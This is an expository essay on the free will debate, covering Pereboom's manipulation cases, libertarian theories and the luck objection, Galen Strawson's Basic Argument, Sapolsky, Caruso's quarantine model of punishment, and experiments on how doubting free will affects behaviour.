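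Ernie's case raises the main problem for the soft line. In a twin universe, the same atoms could come together without Diana, and a man just like Ernie could live the same life. A soft-liner who calls only this second man free has to say that Diana's purpose, thirty years earlier, took away Ernie's freedom without changing anything he thought, felt or did. It would be strange if Ernie had to learn about Diana's plans to find out whether his decisions were up to him.

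People's reactions to such cases may also depend on whether only one person is manipulated, which Pereboom did not intend to test. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports experiments with his cases in which either one agent or everyone in the universe was manipulated. Participants judged the lone victim less free and less responsible. So Plum may seem innocent partly because the scientists singled him out, whereas determinism, if true, applies to everyone. This weakens the step from the early cases to Case 4, but it doesn't give compatibilists an explanation of why being singled out should matter.

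### Saying that Plum may be to blame

McKenna prefers a *hard-line* reply, which rejects the first premise. He accepts that the cases are alike in every way that matters, but starts from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. It is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, since this is just what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about. If the cases are relevantly alike, it is not clear that he lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. To block the argument, McKenna needs only to raise enough doubt about the first premise, not to prove that Plum is responsible.

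Pereboom replies that there are two ways to be undecided about Case 4. One can regard the matter as closed, and then the doubt does carry over to Case 1. Or one can be open to further considerations, and a vivid case of manipulation may settle it. He thinks the second attitude is more reasonable. It probably is, but an open-minded person can also let Case 4 influence her view of Case 1. She might notice how much of Plum's ordinary agency the button leaves in place, and become less sure that he is innocent. The argument gives no neutral grounds for reasoning only from Case 1 to Case 4, so its force depends heavily on how strong the first impression of Case 1 is.

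Many people have a very strong intuition that Plum isn't to blame, which is a problem for the hard line. The hard line allows that he might deserve blame for a decision that scientists deliberately made him reach by pressing a button. Frankfurt similarly held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, the person can be responsible for what he goes on to do with it. This is easier to accept about Ernie, who has had thirty years to live with his character. Perhaps the best compatibilist position is to take the soft line about Plum in Case 1 and the hard line about Ernie, but compatibilists would still need a principle for deciding when manipulation stops excusing people.

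A hard-liner can make it easier to accept that Plum is to blame by pointing out that we can blame the neuroscientists too. If Diana had arranged Mara's birth so that Mara would one day vote to dismiss an innocent man, we could blame Diana for the plan and Mara for wanting his office more than she cared about the truth. Mara would have reason to apologise, and her colleague would have reason not to trust her again. It is harder to say that she would deserve to suffer for the vote even if her suffering did no good. A compatibilist could give up the claim that she deserves to suffer and keep the rest, but that is the only claim Pereboom's argument was meant to refute.

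## Choices that nothing determined

Libertarians can agree with Pereboom that Professor Plum would not be to blame if the past had determined his decision. They deny that the past determines all of our decisions. But the absence of determinism is not enough to make anyone free, since Mara would have no control over a chance twitch of her arm. Libertarians must therefore explain what else a free choice needs, and at what point the past must leave more than one future open.

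Epicurus may have been the first to base free will on undetermined events, if that is why he introduced his swerving atoms. Most of what we know about the swerve comes from a poem by his follower Lucretius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later commentator on Aristotle, as the first clear libertarian. He held that a person who acts freely could have refrained, even given everything that had shaped her character.

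Modern libertarians often borrow a compatibilist theory and add the condition that a person's reasons must cause their decision without guaranteeing it. This makes sense because, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971, a cause need not make its effect inevitable. For example, someone can catch flu from a colleague at a meeting even though they might have sat through the same meeting and stayed well.

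The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts such theories by where they put the indeterminism. Mele has described one that puts it early. Chance affects which of Mara's beliefs come to mind as she deliberates, but once she has judged what is best, her judgement may determine her decision, so that chance plays no part between her judgement and her action. The drawback is that thoughts can settle her decision even though it was not up to her whether they occurred. Incompatibilists object to determinism for much the same reason, so most libertarians want the decision itself to be undetermined until she makes it.

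### Kane's businesswoman

Kane (2009) argues in *Libertarianism* that free will requires ultimate responsibility, the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own purposes. He does not require every free action to be undetermined, so he can credit Luther for the earlier choices that formed Luther's conscience, provided those choices could have gone either way. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions.

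In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted in an alley. She thinks she ought to stop and help, but she badly wants to get to the meeting. In his later work, she makes two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on. Each effort gets in the way of the other, and neither has an exact strength, so the outcome is undetermined. He compares this to a particle in quantum mechanics that may or may not get through a barrier, because its position and momentum are not both exact. He also suggests that such a conflict stirs up chaotic activity in the brain, which could magnify tiny indeterminacies in the neurons.

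Either way, she chooses for a reason of her own, and nobody forces her. By choosing, she also makes that reason the one she most wants to act on. If she stops, her character also changes slightly, making her more inclined to stop in the future.

Campbell (2017) argues in *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* that Kane's scientific picture of the mind makes all choices undetermined, and so undermines Kane's contrast between self-forming actions and actions determined by a settled character. This worry seems fair, since people use the same noisy neurons whether or not they feel torn.

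### The person as the cause

On Kane's theory, events in the businesswoman, such as her efforts and her recognition of reasons, bring about her choice. Pereboom objects that this leaves nothing for her to do, because her reasons for helping and her reasons for going on each make the corresponding choice likely but do not settle which one she makes, and the theory includes nothing else that could settle it.

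Agent-causal theorists answer, as Reid did, that she settles it herself by causing her own choice. Roderick Chisholm revived Reid's idea in the 1960s. He started from Aristotle's remark that a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Chisholm held that the series starts with the man, not with an event in him. He called each of us, when we act, "a prime mover unmoved", because no earlier event causes us to begin the series.

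Timothy O'Connor has worked out the most detailed version. In his view, to decide is to cause oneself to have an intention. A person's desires do not cause her decision, so he needs another way to explain how she can act for a reason. Suppose Mara votes for the roof because she wants a dry building. On O'Connor's account, that desire explains her decision if she already had it, believed that voting for the roof would help satisfy it, and caused in herself an intention to vote that way *in order to* satisfy it. Davidson would object that she could meet all these conditions even if the desire made no difference to what she did. Randolph Clarke therefore proposed a mixed theory, in which Mara and her reasons together cause the decision. Her reasons give each option some chance, but neither decision happens unless she causes it.

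It is hard to say what it means for a person, as opposed to an event, to cause something. When we say that the sun burns skin, we seem to mean that its radiation does. C. D. Broad asked how something that exists throughout a period could explain why an event happens at one moment in it. Mara was there for the whole meeting, so her mere existence cannot explain why she decided when she did.

Some recent philosophers reply that things, not events, are the basic causes everywhere in nature, as when water dissolves sugar. This makes agent causation less mysterious but also less special, since an electron might then be an undetermined cause of what it does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. To explain why Mara is free and the electron is not, we would have to mention her purposes, which compatibilists emphasise too.

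### Settling what was open

Helen Steward thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to decisions. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act at all is to settle something, such as whether one's leg moves now. Nobody can settle what is already settled. If determinism is true, the past settled everything before any of us existed, so there are no actions and no agents.

Steward's argument covers much more than moral choices. *Agency and Incompatibilism* (Clarke, 2014) lists dancing, making a decision and absent-mindedly scratching one's head as examples, along with the activities of cows and spiders. A review in *Philosophy Now* describes her example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts by devious methods. Steward thinks the simplest explanation of its behaviour is that the future was open until the spider settled it.

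If Steward is right, a physicist who proved determinism would also have proved that nobody has ever acted, even to scratch an itch. She replies that we should not assume physics is the only way to find out whether determinism is true. Animals obviously act, and she counts this as evidence against determinism.

Compatibilists will say that Steward demands too much of settling. A goal in the last minute settles a football match even if the past guaranteed that the ball would go in. Mara's deliberation could likewise settle how she votes by making the difference, even if earlier events guaranteed its outcome. Steward needs a reason to think that this weaker kind of settling is not enough for action. Clarke finds her main argument inadequate, and Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, thinks she needs a stronger case.

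### Two Maras

All three accounts face the luck objection. Return to the vote on dismissing Mara's innocent colleague, whose office she wants. She is torn until the chair calls for votes, and then she decides to support the motion and raises her hand. If nothing determined her decision, the objection runs as follows:

1. There could have been a second Mara, exactly like the first in her history, character, thoughts and efforts up to the moment of decision, who kept her hand down.
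2. So nothing about either woman before that moment explains why one voted for the motion and the other did not.
3. If nothing about them explains the difference, it is just a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is just a matter of luck, Mara is not responsible for her vote.

Van Inwagen, though a libertarian himself, illustrates the problem by imagining that God returns the universe to its state a minute before a decision and lets it run again, hundreds of times. If Mara voted for dismissal in about half of the replays, anyone watching would come to think that the next result would be a matter of chance.

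One reply is that both women acted for reasons. The first Mara's ambition made her vote more likely and helped to cause it, so the vote was not entirely luck. This is true, but the second Mara had the same ambition, so ambition can't explain why only one of them acted on it.

Step 4 is a better one to question. We blame people for what they do, not for how they differ from imaginary doubles. Kane describes a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, when nothing determines whether it will break. If it breaks, he is still responsible. Kane applies this to torn decisions. On his account, Mara is making two efforts, so whichever way she decides, she succeeds in something she was trying to do.

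Critics find it irrational to try to make two incompatible choices at once, but it may not be. In Bratman's video game, a player sensibly aims at two targets even though he cannot hit both. But the man with the tabletop is responsible because he freely chose to hit it, so Kane must explain what makes Mara's efforts free. He says they come from a character she formed by earlier choices. That cannot explain the first such choices, which she made as a small child. Mele suggests that a little boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves slight credit, and that responsibility can build up from there. This is plausible as an account of growing up, but if luck removes responsibility, it should remove the boy's slight share too.

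Kane also denies that the two Maras could be exactly alike, because efforts without an exact strength cannot match exactly. His critics answer that the objection works just as well if the women are as alike as possible.

An agent-causal theorist says the difference is not luck, since one Mara caused a decision to vote for dismissal and the other caused a decision not to. But nothing explains why she used her power one way rather than the other. The theorist can reply that an explanation that guaranteed the result would have left her no alternatives. That is a good reply, but Kane can make it too, so appealing to a special kind of cause adds less than it seemed to.

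Steward relies on what she calls a two-way power to act or refrain at a given moment. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, discusses this power as an answer to the luck objection. This answer helps when someone's reasons all point one way. If Mara is wholly in favour of mending the roof, her double need not irrationally vote against it. She only has to be able not to raise her hand at that instant. In the dismissal case, though, it matters a great deal whether Mara acts or refrains, and she and her double have the same two-way power.

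McCall and Lowe argue that the whole process of deliberating is undetermined, and that the replay argument is wrong to locate the indeterminism in a single event at the end. Neil Levy replies in *Bad luck once again* that this does not help, because only chance explains the choice that the process produces.

Most compatibilists want to say that people are free whether or not determinism is true, so they, like libertarians, have to explain how Mara controls her vote if it is undetermined. McKenna (2025) argues that responsiveness to reasons is not enough to solve this problem for them.

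The same reasons could cause Mara's vote whether or not it is determined, so the luck objection does not show that indeterminism gives her less control. But it does make it hard to see how indeterminism gives her *more*. Kane answers that she can exercise her control in either of two directions, but this adds a second option without increasing her control over which one she takes.

### Is the noise in the brain undetermined?

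For libertarians to be right, undetermined events must occur in the brain at about the time of a decision and affect its outcome. Quantum events are the obvious candidates, but physicists disagree about whether they are really undetermined. Experiments based on John Bell's theorem rule out hidden causes that act only locally, but they don't rule out Bohm's deterministic theory, in which distant particles can affect each other.

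Even if quantum events are truly random, they can make our choices undetermined only if they affect neurons. Single quantum events sometimes have large effects, as when a cosmic ray changes a computer's memory or damages DNA in a way that leads to cancer. But Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, finds little evidence that single quantum events generally affect whether a neuron fires, and no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on a single firing of one neuron.

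The brain's warmth and wetness do not show that chance has disappeared from it, although people often say they rule out quantum effects. Contact with warm surroundings quickly destroys the delicate states that a quantum computer needs, but it does not explain why one possible outcome occurs and not another.

Neurons are noisy, and the stochastic accumulator model of the readiness potential includes a random term to represent this noise. But the model would work equally well if the fluctuations were determined and just too complicated to predict. The molecules jostling in a neuron might be like the ball on the frictionless billiard table, whose motion is unpredictable although it follows deterministic laws.

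Potter argues that this sensitivity to tiny differences, known as chaos, shows that the future is open. The outcome of a chaotic process may depend on the hundredth decimal place of some quantity. A finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so he concludes that quantities do not have infinitely many decimal places. If the hundredth place has no value, nothing yet determines the outcome.

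This is an interesting way to understand classical physics, but no experiment requires it. The usual view, on which quantities have exact values, makes the same predictions. Also, a limit on the information we could store in a region may not limit how exact the region's state is. Nobody knows whether the noise in Mara's brain is undetermined.

### Mitchell on the slack in physics

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that organisms make use of this openness. He thinks the arrangement of the atoms in Mara's brain and the laws that govern them allow many next states, so the organism itself can help settle which one comes about.

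He and Potter compare this to a computer, whose program limits where the electrons go without breaking any law of physics. Natural selection favoured creatures whose organisation kept them alive, and later nervous systems that let them act for reasons. On this view, Mara has to exercise control against a background of noise, but the noise does not determine her choices.

Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, replies that physics leaves less room for choice than Mitchell needs. Suppose quantum mechanics gives a 90 per cent chance that Goff will water his dragon tree. If someone made a million exact copies of him, about 900,000 would water it, and another million would give much the same result. Goff thinks that if the choice were entirely up to each copy, the figure should not be so stable. A deterministic law is just one that makes the probability 100 per cent, so he sees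 no reason why a probability of 90 per cent should constrain people any less.

In reply to a similar argument by van Inwagen, Potter argues that people meet endlessly varied situations, so their brains could not store a fixed probability for every possible response. Instead, they have to work out how much each reason matters as they deliberate. Potter's account seems right about deliberation, but it does not answer Goff's argument, in which the probability comes from the physical state of one brain at one moment and doesn't have to be stored anywhere.

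Mitchell could say instead that the figure is stable because the copies share the same good reasons for watering the plant. Physics and those reasons would then both explain the 90 per cent, without competing. But if the two explanations need not compete at 90 per cent, it is hard to see why they must compete at 100 per cent, and Mitchell would then no longer need indeterminism in physics. Goff suggests that the laws of physics describe only what happens when nothing else interferes. Organisms could then have powers of their own even if those laws were deterministic, though he accepts that neurobiologists would have to find evidence of such powers.

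*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary from October 2025, accepts that organisms have real causal powers but denies that indeterminism makes their choices any more up to them. On Potter and Mitchell's own account, an organism has to constrain low-level indeterminism to control what it does. Their example of the computer supports this criticism, because programs control electrons even in machines that engineers design to suppress noise.

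Mitchell has also argued with the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* (2023) denies that anyone has free will. Rome notes in *Do We Have Free Will?* (2025) that many reviewers set the two books against each other. In *Undetermined* (2025), Mitchell says that Sapolsky accepts randomness at the smallest scales but insists that a person's beliefs and desires still lead to a single outcome. Mitchell compares this to thinking that a country's laws and past cases could determine every court sentence automatically, leaving judges nothing to decide. He argues that people in new situations have to judge what matters, often with limited time and no single right answer, and that they can also shape their own characters over the years.

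The comparison with judges gives us good reason to think that deciding differs from looking up an answer, but no reason to think that it is undetermined. A chess program has no stored move for most of the positions that come up and has to compute one, yet it can be completely deterministic. Mitchell does not claim that people ever act free from all prior causes, and much of what he says about judgement and character could be true in a deterministic world.

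### An undetermined choice is still a bodily one

Indeterminism doesn't help someone who wants her choices to be free from her body. On Kane's theory, the businesswoman's efforts are processes in her brain, and one of them causes her to stop or walk on. Physical closure can still be true, since her choice has no sufficient cause of any kind. On Steward's theory, agents are whole animals, so Mara, who settles whether her hand goes up, is a living body.

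Agent causation is less straightforward. Chisholm thought that a man who moves his hand also makes something happen in his brain, even if he knows nothing about it, and that no earlier event causes what happens there. If the man is a living body, his body still caused it. Buckareff, in *Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*, explains that O'Connor treats the power to act freely as emergent, meaning roughly that it arises from a complex organism but is more than the combined powers of its parts. Nobody has observed neurons responding to such a power, or to a soul. An agent-causal theorist could also be a dualist and say that a soul makes the choice, but indeterminism itself doesn't support that idea.

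An undetermined choice is still bodily, so the worry about the brain can return as a worry about luck. In *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore describes Maddy, who gets up from a comfortable couch to fetch a beer although she almost chose to stay. If an indeterministic physical process in her brain caused her to get up, and she did not control that process, she seems to have got up by luck. The nonreductive physicalist's reply to Kim also applies here. If the process realised Maddy's weighing of her options, it did not make the choice in her place. But that reply works just as well if the process was deterministic.

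## Denying free will, and what remains if we do

Mara did not choose the past, nor any chance events that influenced her vote. Some philosophers conclude that she cannot be responsible for her vote, whether the past caused it or chance played a part. They therefore do not need to find out whether determinism is true.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his version of this reasoning the Basic Argument. Applied to Mara's vote to dismiss her innocent colleague, it runs:

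1. When Mara acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So she is truly responsible for her vote only if she is truly responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that led to it.
3. She is truly responsible for how she is only if she consciously chose to be that way and brought it about.
4. She could make such a choice only on the basis of values and preferences she already had.
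5. She would be truly responsible for that choice only if she had also chosen those earlier values, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices.
7. So Mara is not truly responsible for her vote, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

By "true" responsibility, he means the kind people would need for it to make sense to say that God could justly send some of them to hell for ever. Atheists can believe they have it too. In later work he describes it more soberly, as responsibility that can make punishment fair even if it does no good, which is close to basic desert. He thinks that nobody has this responsibility, and that punishing people for their actions is therefore exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

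He accepts that people can change. Mara may notice that she tends to vote against younger colleagues and train herself to stop. But her existing character explains why she wanted to change and how well she succeeded. If a chance event in her brain helped, that was good luck. Even if she had a self or soul that stood apart from her character and decided which of its inclinations to follow, that self would also decide as it did because of how it was.

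Nietzsche had made the central point in section 21 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he argued that a person could bear the whole responsibility for their actions, and relieve God, ancestors, chance and society of it, only by being a *causa sui*, a cause of itself. He called the *causa sui* "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". He mocked the wish for such responsibility, comparing it to trying to pull oneself out of a swamp by one's own hair, as Baron Münchhausen claimed to have done.

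Galen Strawson doubts that the Basic Argument can change how choosing feels. Suppose you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake, and someone on the steps of the shop is collecting for Oxfam. What you do next will seem completely up to you, even if you accepted the argument that morning.

### Can responsibility begin by degrees?

Critics mostly attack the claim that to be responsible for an action, a person must also be responsible for the character behind it, because the regress depends on that claim. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that this requirement is far stricter than anything in ordinary moral thought. To stop the regress, Mara would need to make a first choice that made her responsible for her character, but she would already have to be responsible for the character from which she made that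 choice. Even a being who had made infinitely many choices could not meet this requirement. Hartman concludes that if the requirement is true of any kind of responsibility, it is a kind people never believed they had.

Like Mele, he thinks responsibility can build up from childhood. Once a child can recognise moral reasons and control herself in light of them, she is slightly responsible for what she does. Her choices help shape her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too, and therefore more responsible for her later choices.

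Galen Strawson could reply that even the first slight share is a matter of luck. But many abilities develop from conditions that don't include them. A child, for example, learns her first language without already having one in which to decide to learn it. A sceptic will answer that desert, unlike fluency, has to be fair. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that desert requires fairness all the way back to birth.

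Hartman suspects that people accept the requirement because they generalise from cases like JoJo, the dictator's son, whose upbringing damaged his sense of right and wrong. A decent upbringing is just as much a matter of luck, but it gives a child that sense. Ordinary judgements also support both sides. We praise a man who stops to help a beggar, even if a passer-by who ignored the beggar would have stopped too had his parents raised him equally well. The Basic Argument is very convincing when it concludes that nobody could deserve hell, but it is much less clear that Mara must have created herself before her colleague can fairly reproach her.

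### What different sceptics deny

Baruch Spinoza wrote in his *Ethics* (1677) that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of the causes. In a letter, he imagined a stone that becomes conscious in mid-flight and believes it keeps moving because it wants to. He still believed in a kind of freedom, which is acting from one's own nature instead of being pushed about by outside things. People come closer to it through understanding. If Mara works out why she dreads being in a minority so much, the dread may lose some of its power over her. Causes have determined her insight too, so she may be lucky enough to achieve Spinoza's freedom, but she doesn't deserve blame if she fails to.

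Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso deny only that people have the control needed for basic desert. Pereboom uses his four-case argument against compatibilists, but he thinks agent causation of the kind O'Connor describes would give people enough control if it existed. He sees no good evidence that it does. So a discovery about the brain could in principle refute him, but not Galen Strawson, who thinks true responsibility is impossible.

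Neil Levy's *Hard Luck* (2011) argues that luck rules out free will, whether or not determinism is true. Mara was lucky or unlucky in the traits she started with. She might become responsible for them through what she later does about them, but Levy thinks luck affects those choices too. If she tries to resist her ambition to get her colleague's office, how hard she tries may depend on the character she started with, or on whether she happens to remember that he was kind to her that morning. Hartman's distinction between luck that gives people self-control and luck that destroys it is a fair reply to half of this. It is harder to explain why Mara should deserve blame if she didn't happen to remember his kindness.

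### Sapolsky's history of an action

In *Determined*, Sapolsky explains behaviour by tracing its causes back in time. Neurons fired a second before the act. Their firing depended on what the person had just seen or smelled, on hormones over the previous hours and days, and on stress over the previous months. Before that came adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes, and the culture of the person's ancestors. He finds no gap in this history where free will could enter. He challenges anyone who disagrees to show him a neuron, or a whole brain, that acted independently of this history, and he concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise.

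Sapolsky's challenge assumes that free will would have to be a cause with no history. Compatibilists deny this, so they can accept everything he says about hormones and childhood. Someone could write an equally full history of how a woman came to speak Portuguese, from her genes to the town where she grew up, and it would explain her ability without showing that she lacks it. Likewise, a history of how Mara became able to weigh evidence and resist a bad impulse explains the control she has. To show that she has none, Sapolsky would need evidence that her decisions do not respond to reasons.

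He does have evidence that some people's control is poor. Severe abuse in childhood, or heavy drinking by a pregnant mother, can impair the parts of a child's brain that are important for self-control. This is a good reason to excuse more people than courts now do, and a compatibilist can agree.

Sapolsky answers that Mara did nothing to earn her healthy brain, just as others did nothing to earn their damaged ones. That is true, but it matters only if people must earn the abilities they act with before they can deserve anything for acting. That requirement is the disputed step in the Basic Argument. Biology supports the claim that we act as we do because of how we are, and does so in far more detail than philosophers ever did, but it cannot establish what desert requires.

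### Resentment without a theory

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought both sides of the debate were looking for a justification nobody needs. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he started from how people react to one another. If someone treads on Mara's foot, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or did it out of contempt, but she will resent it only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference people show us.

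We stop resenting someone if we learn that he meant no harm, for example because he stepped on our foot without seeing it. We also stop if he is a small child or severely deluded, and we then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Determinism gives us neither of these reasons to stop resenting everyone, because it does not imply that nobody ever acts out of ill will, and it cannot imply that everyone is abnormal.

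Strawson also doubted that people could take the objective attitude towards everyone all the time, because that would end friendship and love as we know them. He thought that if we could choose whether to do so, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true.

Sceptics answer that an emotion can be natural, and even unavoidable, without being fair. Many people can't help feeling jealous of a partner who has done nothing wrong. Sceptics also point out that people already often soften towards a violent man when they hear how his parents treated him, and think we would soften towards everyone if we knew enough about the causes of their actions. Morse would object that damage to such a man's capacities counts in his favour, but the mere fact that his conduct had causes does not.

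Pereboom adds that giving up resentment would not force us into the objective attitude. Mara's colleague could still be hurt and disappointed, tell her so, and hope for an apology. P. F. Strawson seems right that nobody consults physics before resenting an insult. But a practice that doesn't rest on a theory can still be unfair by its own standards, and he did not show that resentment is fair by its own.

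### What sceptics keep

A sceptic about free will still has to make decisions, such as how to vote at a meeting. In Pereboom's view, she can deliberate sincerely if she doesn't yet know what she will decide and believes that her deliberation will make a difference. Both conditions can be met even if only one future is possible. Galen Strawson also accepts that people have the freedom compatibilists describe. In his encyclopedia entry, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, he gives the example of a hijacked aeroplane's pilot, who still chooses to do as the hijackers tell him, and usually chooses responsibly.

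The sceptic can also judge that dismissing an innocent man is wrong because of what it does to him. Philosophers disagree more about whether she can say that Mara *ought* to have voted against the dismissal if Mara could not have done so. Pereboom replies that we can use "ought" to recommend the better action, and so guide Mara next time, without implying that she deserves blame. He also keeps a kind of blame, in which the colleague protests so that Mara will improve and they can be reconciled. Praise is no longer deserved either, so if Mara had risked her job to defend the colleague, she would not have deserved credit just for doing so.

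### Quarantine instead of retribution

People may isolate someone with a deadly infectious disease to protect themselves, even if she is not to blame for having it. In *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021), Caruso builds on Pereboom's use of this comparison to argue that the same right of self-defence allows a state to detain violent offenders even if they don't deserve to suffer. The comparison also limits the state, which may restrict an offender's liberty only as much as safety requires and must treat him decently, help him to change, and release him when he is no longer dangerous. Health officials would rather prevent an epidemic than isolate its victims, and Caruso likewise wants governments to prevent crime by dealing with causes such as poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness.

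The model suits the schoolteacher with the tumour. Once surgeons had removed the source of the danger, he could go home, and making him suffer would have achieved nothing. The model is less satisfying for a woman who poisons her rich aunt for the inheritance and has no other rich relatives, because she may no longer be a danger to anyone. The state could detain her to deter other people, but a sceptic would have to explain why it may use her for this when she doesn't deserve it.

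The main objection is that if danger rather than guilt justifies detention, a state with a good test for future violence could lock up people who have committed no crime, just as officials quarantine carriers of a disease before they infect anyone. Retributivists, who believe that punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve, can forbid punishing these people because they have done nothing wrong. Caruso replies that predictions of violence are often wrong, that liberty matters a great deal, and that treatment or supervision would usually be enough. These are good reasons at present, but some would weaken as tests improved, and his model does allow detention in extreme cases. Existing legal systems face the problem too, since they detain some mentally ill people who have committed no crime. But they treat this as an exception to the rule that the state may lock up only the guilty, and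 Caruso has given up the usual basis for that rule.

### Does doubting free will change how people behave?

The philosopher Saul Smilansky has warned that morality would suffer badly if people stopped believing in free will. Pereboom and Caruso expect people to become less vindictive instead. Psychologists have tried to find out who is right by giving people arguments against free will and watching what they do.

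The best-known evidence for Smilansky's side comes from *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). Some participants read a text that encouraged belief in determinism, and others read a neutral one. They then solved arithmetic problems on a computer that showed them the answers unless they prevented it, supposedly because of a fault. Those who had read the deterministic text let the answers appear more often. In a second experiment, participants who had read deterministic statements overpaid themselves for their work.

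Other researchers could not repeat this. In *Many Labs 5*, 621 people took part in either a close copy of the arithmetic experiment or a version with an easier text. Those who read the argument against free will cheated about as much as those who didn't. They also believed in free will about as much, so the text may not have persuaded them. But participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), ran five studies with almost 2,500 people and also found little support for the original result.

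*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combines 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Effects are measured by *g*, which is nearly the same as the *d* used for studies of planning. A positive number in the table means people who were exposed to arguments against free will scored higher than the comparison group. The last column corrects for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

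| What researchers measured | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

So the arguments slightly weakened people's belief in free will, but there is no good evidence that they changed behaviour. The corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment are uncertain because they rest on so few experiments, and a small effect could still exist. Two other studies lowered belief but found no change in more basic mental processes. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* measured how much people slow down after making a mistake, and *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* (2022) measured how well they pick up a hidden pattern.

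It is also unclear what the arguments persuaded people of. In experiments that used one common questionnaire, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues found that belief in dualism fell about as much as belief in free will, while belief in determinism rose less. Participants may have concluded that they have no soul, but most people do not think that lacking a soul rules out free will.

They may not have changed their minds for long, either. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that people who had read such a text still reported weaker belief in free will a week later. But when the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questions with the earlier reading, the effect a week later disappeared. Some people were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

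Outside such experiments, belief in free will did not correlate with helpful behaviour in more than 900 people, according to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre. *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory* (St Quinton, 2024) found that incompatibilist sceptics considered their lives no less meaningful or satisfying than people who believed in free will more strongly did.

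The newest experiments test whether denying free will has benefits. Spinoza thought that when someone harms us, we hate him more if we imagine that he acted freely than if we think he had to do it. Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026) describes two relevant experiments. In one, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone, and those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more. In the other, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and those who read such arguments were more forgiving and felt less hatred. The University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs*, which appears to summarise the experiment on self-forgiveness, gives a *d* of 0.36, a small to moderate effect.

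The comparison group in the self-forgiveness experiment read arguments *for* free will, which may have made them harder on themselves and so partly explain the difference. Participants also rated their own feelings soon after reading, so some may again have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A survey of 8,917 people in 44 countries, from the same research programme, found that those who believed more strongly in free will thought people who lied or acted selfishly deserved more punishment. This fits the experiments, but people who already like to punish may also find free will easier to believe in.

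In both experiments, participants who had read the case against free will still agreed that the person who did the harm was responsible and at fault. They may have given up only the harsher part of blame, as Pereboom recommends. Or they may never have become sceptics, which would not be surprising after reading one short text.
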